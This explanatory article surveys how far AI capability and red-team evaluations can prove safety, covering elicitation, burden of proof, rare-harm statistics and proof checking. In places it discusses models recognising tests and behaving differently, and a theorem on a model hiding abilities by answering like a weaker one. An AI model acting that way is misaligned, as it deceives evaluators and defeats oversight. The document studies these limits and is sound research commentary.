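# Standards of proof for AI capability evaluations, and how far their claims are trusted

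## What an AI evaluation claims and what it takes to prove it

An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests used to support a claim about what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure useful skills such as programming, and others look for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models publish their results in system cards, the reports released with each new model. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a pause). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Governments and outside commercial, academic and non-profit groups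 also test models. Decisions to release, withhold or regulate a model now draw on these results, so it matters how much a given test can establish and why people who did not run it believe the reported results.

### From a score to a safety claim

In 2024, Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 used a fixed set of test problems to measure how well language models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. A developer could have reported that number in a system card and concluded that the model would be of little use to hackers.

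The conclusion follows only if four more things are true. The benchmark's problems have to measure the ability that matters, which is attacking real software. The 5% score has to reflect the best the model can do. The test has to resemble the conditions in which people would use the model. And whatever threshold the developer had in mind, say 50%, has to mark the level at which real danger starts.

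The assumption about best effort failed within months. Google researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better problem-solving procedure. It then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites the episode as a plain case of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and surrounding software. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) cites a finding that, for models of 2023, even subtle changes in prompt formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

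Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In a safety argument, failure on the test task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for the dangerous task, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out. For example, a model that cannot exploit a buffer overflow may still help an attacker get into the same network by writing an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

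Test results can overstate or understate how useful or risky a model will be in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and often seem to overstate usefulness because benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real work. Tests can also understate risk, because real attackers may have more time than the testers had and may try things the testers did not. A newer difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

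Finally, thresholds depend on a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by which route. A route that nobody has thought of will have no test. Developers who want warning about their next model also look for precursor abilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart see no current method for establishing either condition.

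*Declare and Justify* proposes a rule to address these worries. A developer that relies on evaluations would publish and defend the assumptions behind them, and outside experts would review the defence. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the reviewers found the defence inadequate. The disclosure requirement is easy to accept, since it takes little effort and shows critics which assumptions to challenge. The halting requirement is stricter than it first looks. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend the assumptions where the worry is human misuse, because testers then only need to elicit more from the model than likely attackers could. For a system that might cause harm on its own initiative, they say it is unclear how anyone could justify a claim that testing had elicited its full capabilities. They also want high-risk development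 to continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Together, these positions mean the rule would stop work today on any system that poses a serious risk of autonomous harm. Readers who object to that could still accept the disclosure requirement.

The same complaint arises for benchmarks unrelated to danger. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference, never a direct measurement, because anyone who treats it as evidence of capability already has some theory of what being capable at the task means. They propose that researchers write that theory down on an Evaluation Card.

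### "The model can" and "the model cannot"

Testers can show that a model is able to do something with a single success, as long as they exclude a leaked answer, a scoring mistake and a lucky guess. A rule-out claim, that a system lacks a capability or shows a behaviour less often than a stated rate, is much harder to support. An outright claim that a model cannot do something means that no prompt, tool, budget or later improvement in technique will enable it to, and no list of failed attempts covers all of those.

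Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a test result with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the first hypothesis is that some method would get a certain harmful output from the model, and the second is that no method would. If testers obtain the output and reproduce it, using a procedure that raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, the ratio is about 100, and the finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. If testers don't obtain the output, the ratio is close to 1, because a capable model that produces the output very rarely would probably give the same clean result. Such a result is almost no evidence either way. Kaur adds that when the question is how often a model misbehaves, and an unsafe model would misbehave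 fairly often, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, depending on the harm rate and the number of trials.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) mathematically derives a stricter limit for a model that might hide its abilities. It describes the tester and the model by the pairs of inputs each can tell apart. If the model can tell apart every pair that the tester can, and perhaps more, and it knows which pairs the tester can tell apart, it can ignore its extra distinctions and reply exactly as a weaker model would. Its replies then don't reveal the hidden ability. If the model instead confuses two inputs that the tester can tell apart, it has to answer both in the same way, and a tester who tries both will see the failure. Behaviour can therefore establish a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but not an upper bound. Pressing the model harder does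 not raise the lower bound, though a tester who can tell more inputs apart may.

The theorem covers only an idealised agent with no memory from one question to the next. It concerns the agent's ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which doesn't guarantee success. Whether any actual model conceals anything is a separate, empirical question. Still, if Mahran is right, every argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability tacitly assumes that the model cooperated, and a developer following *Declare and Justify* would have to declare that assumption too.

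Outside safety work, researchers generalize about AI with much less care. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers tested particular models. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode (extra computation before the answer) disclosed whether it was on. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The audit reran no experiments, so it does not show which conclusions are wrong. But a doctor or legislator who reads in an abstract that AI fails at some task often has no way to find out exactly which model and settings were tested.

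### Derivation, testing and authority

People believe claims about AI systems on three grounds, usually in combination: derivation, testing and authority. In a derivation, the conclusion follows from stated premises by steps that others can check. A computer-verified mathematical proof is the purest example, and Mahran's theorem also belongs here. A derivation can still mislead if its premises don't fit the world. In testing, somebody measures something that others could measure again. Its weak points are the four assumptions behind the buffer-overflow score. Authority means believing a claim because of who makes it, such as a developer, a government agency or a panel of experts. Trusting authority is often reasonable, since nobody can check everything, but it exposes the listener to the speaker's errors and interests.

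The reason for believing an evaluation result depends on a person's access to the evidence. When a developer tests an unreleased model and publishes a percentage in the system card, the staff who ran the test believe the number because of the test, while a reader without the model, prompts or transcripts believes it on the company's authority. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference set reproducibility requirements so that such claims rest on testing again. The requirements would cover claims that a model lacks a concerning capability and claims that the evaluation was sufficient to justify a release. Support for this aim is wide. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the AI ethics and AI safety literatures and found that the most common theme, which it labels "Safety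 claims must earn evidential authority", appears in about three quarters of the papers on each side.

### Borrowed standards

The standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before people accept a claim for a given decision. The burden of proof is the duty to supply that evidence, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The two can vary separately. In an English or American criminal court, the prosecution has the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the claimant has the burden but need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. A defendant can therefore avoid conviction and still owe damages on the same facts.

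The choice of who bears the burden of proof has already changed what AI companies do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These developers treated the models as if they could provide that help, a practice known as precautionary classification. If the burden had been on those who suspected danger, the same test results would have justified releasing the models without the extra safeguards.

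Experimental science expresses its standard of proof as an error rate. Researchers assume that there is no effect and calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one they observed. Many fields accept 1 in 20. Particle physicists want five standard deviations, roughly 1 in 3.5 million, before they announce a discovery, and they hope a second experiment will find the same thing. Apollo Research presents these practices as a model for evaluators. But the usual test assumes no effect unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, this means presuming the model harmless, which puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects otherwise without any argument for putting it there.

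American courts have a separate rule about which expert evidence a jury may hear. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector, a federal appeals court held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" (quoted in LSU Law Center's *The Frye Rule*). The U.S. Supreme Court replaced that rule in federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), a suit over the drug Bendectin, though some states still follow *Frye*. Under *Daubert*, trial judges decide whether to admit expert evidence. The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) lists what they consider, including whether the technique rests on a testable hypothesis, whether it has been peer reviewed and what its known or potential error rate is. General acceptance is still one of the factors, according to a commentary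 from the Manhattan Institute.

The two rules would treat AI evaluation differently. Under a rule like *Frye*, a method counts once specialists agree on it, and Hatheway (2026) complains in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the people able to test the strongest models work for the companies that build them. Under a rule like *Daubert*, someone would have to consider how often the method is wrong. For a test meant to show that a model lacks an ability, the relevant figure is how often the test clears a model that has it. Testers could estimate this by training a model to conceal a skill and counting how often their method misses it, but a system card that reports only a low score does not give this figure.

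Drug manufacturers must provide evidence before a product goes on sale. A 1962 American law, passed after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, requires them to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, because recovery alone doesn't show that the drug worked. Kaur concludes from this history that a trial supports a claim only in proportion to its power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

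In hazardous industries, an operator may have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) cites the American nuclear rule that a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this frequency because they can list the ways a reactor fails and have failure rates for many of its parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that this approach transfers badly to AI because a traditional safety case starts from a full list of hazards before operation begins, whereas AI developers discover new capabilities and risks only after testing a model in conditions like those of deployment.

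### Who has to prove what

Wasil and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI. Regulators would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and a company would have to show that its activities stay below every limit. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The company could draw on the model's outputs, studies of its internal workings, its training process, and operational matters such as security and emergency plans. As an illustration, the proposal sets the limit for AI-enabled biological weapons at 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't specify a period or number of models, whereas the reactor rule counts years of operation. The proposal also acknowledges that in 2024 research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a case.

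The United States government leaned the same way at the time. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said that AI makers should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed. But the agency worried that compulsory licensing would protect established companies from new competitors.

Opponents reply that nobody can supply the proof. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against modelling AI policy on the Food and Drug Administration, asks what safety means for a general-purpose tool, who defines it and how long the proof would take. Without answers, a duty to prove safety before release amounts to a ban. Supporters can say that they want evidence that meets a set standard, not certainty, and that nuclear regulators get no more than this. That is a fair answer, but they must then name the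 standard and a method of meeting it, and they do not yet have one for the rarest and worst harms.

The essay also argues that too much caution can kill people. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and the essay cites estimates that delays to drugs of this class led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when a drug harms people but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. This is a good point about incentives, and it would apply to an AI regulator that held back a model useful in diagnosis. The essay's contrast between the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes and the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts is weaker, because the drug figure runs from first discovery to registration, and most of that time is not spent on the regulator's review. The risks also fall on different people, since a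 bad drug mainly harms those who take it, while the harms that safety frameworks describe would fall largely on people who never used the model.

Ball raises a different objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubting that any single licensing body could manage risks as varied as those of a general-purpose technology. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, values the drug model for the information it forces companies to produce. This seems to critics and supporters alike the easiest part to keep, since a regulator can require a well-run trial without claiming that it will prove an AI model safe.

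<!-- Correction to the last sentence above: for "This seems to me-too critics and supporters alike the part easiest to keep", read "Critics and supporters alike could keep this part". -->

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. The order that the president signed in June set up nominally voluntary testing. Within weeks, however, the administration had used export controls against Anthropic's model Claude Fable, leading the company to shut it down temporarily, and OpenAI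 had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request.

Developers now carried a burden of proof, but no standard defined how to meet it. *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from that June, observed that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to show. It predicted that every request for release would be refused until somebody wrote a standard. Fable did return within weeks, with new guardrails, after private negotiations. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval but judges the improvised process worse in some respects, because a formal regime would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

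Anthropic accepts compulsory testing, but its proposed bill would leave the government to prove that a model is dangerous enough to halt. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that frontier models, like airplanes, should undergo testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill the company later proposed would let only the Commerce Department request a halt and only federal judges in Washington order one. The risk would have to be imminent and involve at least $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of at least 50 people. Independent evaluators would assess whether those conditions held, and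 if their evidence was inconclusive, the model would stay on the market.

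## A clean red-team result and the harm rates it can rule out

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can fail. Testers of language models often use a fixed list of adversarial prompts, which are requests written to draw out harmful answers. A judge, either a person or another program, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. AdvBench, one of the most widely used lists, has 520 prompts. Suppose a developer gives a new model each prompt once and the judge marks no answer as harmful. This clean result is evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on the harm rate at issue, meaning the share of such prompts that would draw a harmful answer if testing went on indefinitely.

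### The rule of three

If the harm rate is p, n independent prompts all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 2%, a model would pass all 520 prompts about 3 times in 100,000, so the clean result practically rules out that rate. At 0.1%, it would pass them all 59% of the time, so the result can't rule that rate out.

Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the harm rate p that would give a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers in n prompts. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound is 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, about one harmful answer in 174.

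The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 30 such operations can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

The 95% means that a tester who always uses the rule will set the bound too low at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Even a model that meets the bound could have a harm rate of 0.57%, which is about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of this kind.

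### How far a clean sheet should shift belief

Kaur brings prior belief into the calculation with a likelihood ratio. Let p be the harm rate of a model that is too dangerous to release, and let rp be the harm rate of an acceptable one, where r is a number between 0 and 1. The dangerous model produces a clean sheet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and the acceptable model with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio, Λ (lambda), is therefore

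Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

and a clean sheet multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by Λ. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, so that the acceptable model does harm half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim.

With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of danger at about 7%. With a dangerous rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the same person should lower that probability only from 50% to about 44%.

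Comparing with a model that never does harm (r = 0) lowers Λ to 0.005 at the 1% rate, where the evidence was already strong, but only to 0.59 at the 0.1% rate. A developer might argue that this is the proper comparison and that r = 0.5 makes the test needlessly hard, but the change does little to strengthen the evidence on the rarer harm.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ (tau):

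n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p) / (1 − rp)) ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

A harm that is ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur's figures for r = 0.5 are as follows.

| What the clean sheet should achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

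The threshold τ expresses a standard of proof as a number, which Kaur derives from how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the odds of danger before the test are O, the threshold is 1/(L × O). A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a needless delay and starts from even odds has a threshold of 0.01. Meeting it takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate, so AdvBench is too small. A second regulator who weighs the errors the same way but starts from odds of 1 to 9 needs only 478 prompts and would accept the same result, so the two disagree about release even though neither has misread the data.

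### Rates that no affordable benchmark can reach

Rarer harms take more prompts to test for, so any limit on the number of prompts leaves some harms too rare to test adequately. Kaur calculates that with a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of danger if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For the regulator who wants to divide the odds by 100, the result is insufficient for any harm rarer than about 9 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because the true rates are contested and largely unmeasured. If one is, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

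The figure of 100,000 is a judgement about how many queries testers can run, and automation has made that number more manageable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each dangerous chemical or biological substance they studied. Running ten times as many queries would only move the limit to harms ten times rarer, though. A harm with a rate of 1.4 in a million would still occur about 1,400 times in a billion requests of the same kind.

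Jones and colleagues also found a partial way around the limit, because it applies only when each prompt yields a plain yes or no. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that drew a harmless answer once may still have a small probability of drawing a harmful one. They estimated that probability for every prompt, fitted a line to the ten highest values relating the size of the probability to the rarity of such prompts, and extended the line to much larger numbers of prompts. This lets a tester see the risk rising before any harmful answer has appeared.

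Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In tests on the single riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer about a coming problem, but a tenfold error could easily put a model on the wrong side of a release threshold. The method also assumes that the trend continues beyond the data and that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. It needs fewer prompts, but a developer would have to defend its assumption about the rarest cases.

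### One harmful answer against a clean sheet

When harms are rare, one harmful answer among 520 shifts the odds of danger more than a clean result does. If the dangerous rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, one harmful answer multiplies the odds by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3. If both rates are much lower but in the same proportion, a clean result barely changes the odds, and a single harmful answer nearly doubles them.

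For common harms, however, a single harmful answer can be evidence that the model is acceptable. In 520 prompts, a dangerous model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful answers, and an acceptable model with a 0.5% rate should produce two or three. Seeing only one divides the odds that the model is dangerous by almost 7, and seeing none divides them by almost 14.

Kaur calculates that the two results carry equal weight when the dangerous rate is about 0.13%, and emphasises that above this rate the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. This is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because above about 0.27% both results favour the acceptable model, and the clean sheet simply favours it more. A clean sheet outweighs a harmful answer that is evidence of danger only when the dangerous rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison also applies only to how often a model does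 harm, since one reproduced case is still enough to show that it can.

### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

Red teams that attack a model with more skill than a fixed list of attacks allows often advertise their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output. When a red team that usually succeeds fails against a new model, whether that failure shows the model is safe also depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against models that are in fact acceptable.

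Kaur writes q₁ for the procedure's success rate against dangerous models and q₀ for its success rate against acceptable ones. After n failed attempts, the likelihood ratio is ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, an attempt fails 10% of the time against a dangerous model and 90% of the time against an acceptable one, so a single failure divides the odds of danger by 9. With a fixed list of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers at a 0.1% harm rate.

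Suppose that q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85. Failure is unusual with either kind of model, and each failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Five in a row divide them by 7.6, which is still less than a single failure of the sharper procedure does. If both rates were 0.9, no number of failures would change the odds. Kaur chose these values as illustrations, but whatever the values are, readers can't judge how much evidence a failure provides unless the success rate for acceptable models is reported too.

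Developers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. They often build such models but, according to Kaur, almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Evaluation awareness is another problem, because a new model that recognises the test may hold back where the reference model did not. Its clean result would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

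An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. A second trial requires another person to start again with nothing carried over from the first. An evaluator who counts each prompt as a trial greatly exaggerates the evidence, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

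Success rates also depend on what testers count as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled 392 answers to each request for its own method and judged the most harmful-looking one, but judged only a single answer for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so the gap may come more from the difference in sampling than from the methods. Low rates need the same scrutiny, because a developer can get one by sampling only one answer to each request.

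### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) starts from the assumption that a model is dangerous, rather than harmless as in the usual significance test. A policy sets a threshold p₀, the highest tolerable success rate at a dangerous task. The tester runs n independent trials, counts k successes and calculates the chance of seeing k or fewer if the true rate were exactly p₀. If that chance is below, say, 5%, the tester rejects the assumption of danger and concludes that the true rate is below p₀. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses a test of this type to certify that a reasoning model can safely cut its thinking short.

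If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, it would have a 0.5% chance of giving none in 520 prompts, so a model that gives none passes at a 1% threshold. It would also pass with one harmful answer, since the chance of at most one is 3.4%, but not with two, since the chance of at most two is 11%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the chance of no harmful answers is 59%, so no result from 520 prompts would be good enough to pass.

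The power of such a test is the probability that a model whose true harm rate is below the threshold will pass. At the 1% threshold, a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes AdvBench about 90% of the time, but a model at 0.5% passes only about 27% of the time, even though it is also below the threshold. A developer with a borderline model therefore has a reason to run more trials. Under the usual presumption of harmlessness, the developer has a reason to run fewer, because a small test is less likely to find any harm.

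Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version that can stop early, based on the sequential probability ratio test. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial, lowering it slightly for a harmless answer and raising it sharply for a harmful one. Testing ends when the ratio crosses a lower limit, which clears the model, or an upper limit, which does not. When the capability is truly absent, the sequential test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

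The guarantees hold because the tester sets both limits beforehand. Looser stopping rules are dangerous when harm is rare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that estimates of failure stabilize after about 20 to 50 answers to the same prompt, and suggests that testers could stop there. But a prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 100 tries has a 60% chance of drawing none in 50, which would make the estimate look stable at zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a software package designed with this problem in mind. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the package by default multiplies the calculated uncertainty by five, which delays stopping and gives a rare success more time to appear.

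A developer who tests for many capabilities at once must also correct for the number of tests. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one false clearance can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten is allowed only a 0.5% chance of a false clearance. For one clean run of 520 prompts, this raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.57% to just over 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a Simes correction, which ranks the results and is less strict when several of them are strong.

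A strict correction is cautious here only because the test's default assumption is that the system is dangerous. In studies of how much AI helps people do harm, the default assumption is usually that there is no effect, so a strict correction could hide a real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends lenient corrections for those studies.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur's audit of eight public test suites illustrates how large such shortfalls can be. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a harmful answer 73% of the time. Ruling out that rate at the 5% level takes 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers, but the largest of the eight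 suites has 2,100 prompts.

Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes even more data, because both harm rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%, even though that many prompts can be enough to show that a single model's harm rate is below 1%.

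### When the assumptions fail

This arithmetic treats AdvBench's 520 prompts as independent trials, but they are far from independent. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% are near-identical to at least one other prompt. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a slight rewording of it, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

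Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly the answers within a family agree, with 1 meaning that they always do. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a ρ of 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent prompts. The upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%, and the likelihood ratio for a 1% harm rate would rise from 0.07 to 0.25, which is weaker evidence against that rate. In families of 25 with the same ρ, they would count as about 153, for a bound of about 2% and a ratio of 0.46. These values are illustrative, and Kaur warns that the correction is approximate. But treating similar prompts as independent always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

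Running each prompt several times does not solve the problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. The 4 in 328 is a reasonable estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and the share of those that are harmful can't be calculated from the card.

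The prompts also have to resemble the requests that the model will receive in use. If they don't, even a million clean trials place no limit on harm outside the test, because all the harm may come from kinds of requests that the test left out. Golchin and Wetter argue that AdvBench is unrealistic because its requests express bad intentions in phrases that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely use. A model could therefore do well by learning to refuse requests that contain those phrases.

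Kaur compared AdvBench and another list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weak evidence because most of those users were not attempting anything harmful, and a good adversarial test should look different from ordinary conversation. The benchmarks should instead be compared with a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of none that is public.

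Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study in general terms when tests on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks (*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*). When a claim must hold across several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ. A developer who wants one benchmark to cover students, programmers and determined attackers would first need to know how differently these groups use the model.

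The third assumption is a fixed and accurate scoring rule. If the judge becomes more lenient halfway through, the harm rate before the change and the harm rate after it are different quantities, and adding up the trials makes no sense. A judge who is consistent but misses things does a subtler kind of damage. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected observed rate as

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

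where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers and never raises a false alarm, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%. The clean sheet then limits the true rate to about 1.15%, twice the reported bound.

The formula also gives a reason to be suspicious of perfect scores. A judge who wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would raise about five false alarms in 520 prompts, so a result with no flags suggests that the judge flags very little. The judge may be precise or too lenient, and a developer can find out which by giving the judge some answers known to be harmful.

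Medical studies of side effects have the same problem. When a study reports that a treatment caused no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, add that a study will tend to underestimate a drug's effect on the liver if researchers apply the criteria for liver damage inconsistently.

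A judge may also make different mistakes with different models, which can distort comparisons between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the observed rate is 46% for one model, where the judge misses more harm, and 60% for the other, where it raises more false alarms. Researchers found that, in practice, two automated judges both often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

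Readers could allow for much of this if developers published the details. Kaur proposes that developers report, for each category of harm, the exact numbers of trials and harmful answers, what they counted as a trial, how closely results agree across similar prompts, and how the procedure performs on a positive control. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. For the others, readers can't calculate even the simplest upper bound.

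## AI mathematical proofs that a computer can check

In 2026 AI models proved a series of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and developers published many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. Claims backed by such proofs are among the best-supported claims about AI capability, because a reader who distrusts the developer can rerun the check.

### How a proof checker works

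A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from the ones before. AI companies mostly use Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, and Mathlib, Lean's large library of definitions and proved theorems.

In Lean, a mathematical statement works like a label, and a proof is an object that carries the label. Suppose the library contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even. Lean treats this proof as a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. Given 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, it returns a proof that 12 is even. If someone instead gives it 10 and a proof that 10 is a multiple of 5, the label on that proof isn't the one the function requires, so Lean rejects the step. A long proof consists of a vast number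 of these steps, nested inside one another. A small program called the kernel checks that the labels match at every step and that the label on the final object matches the theorem.

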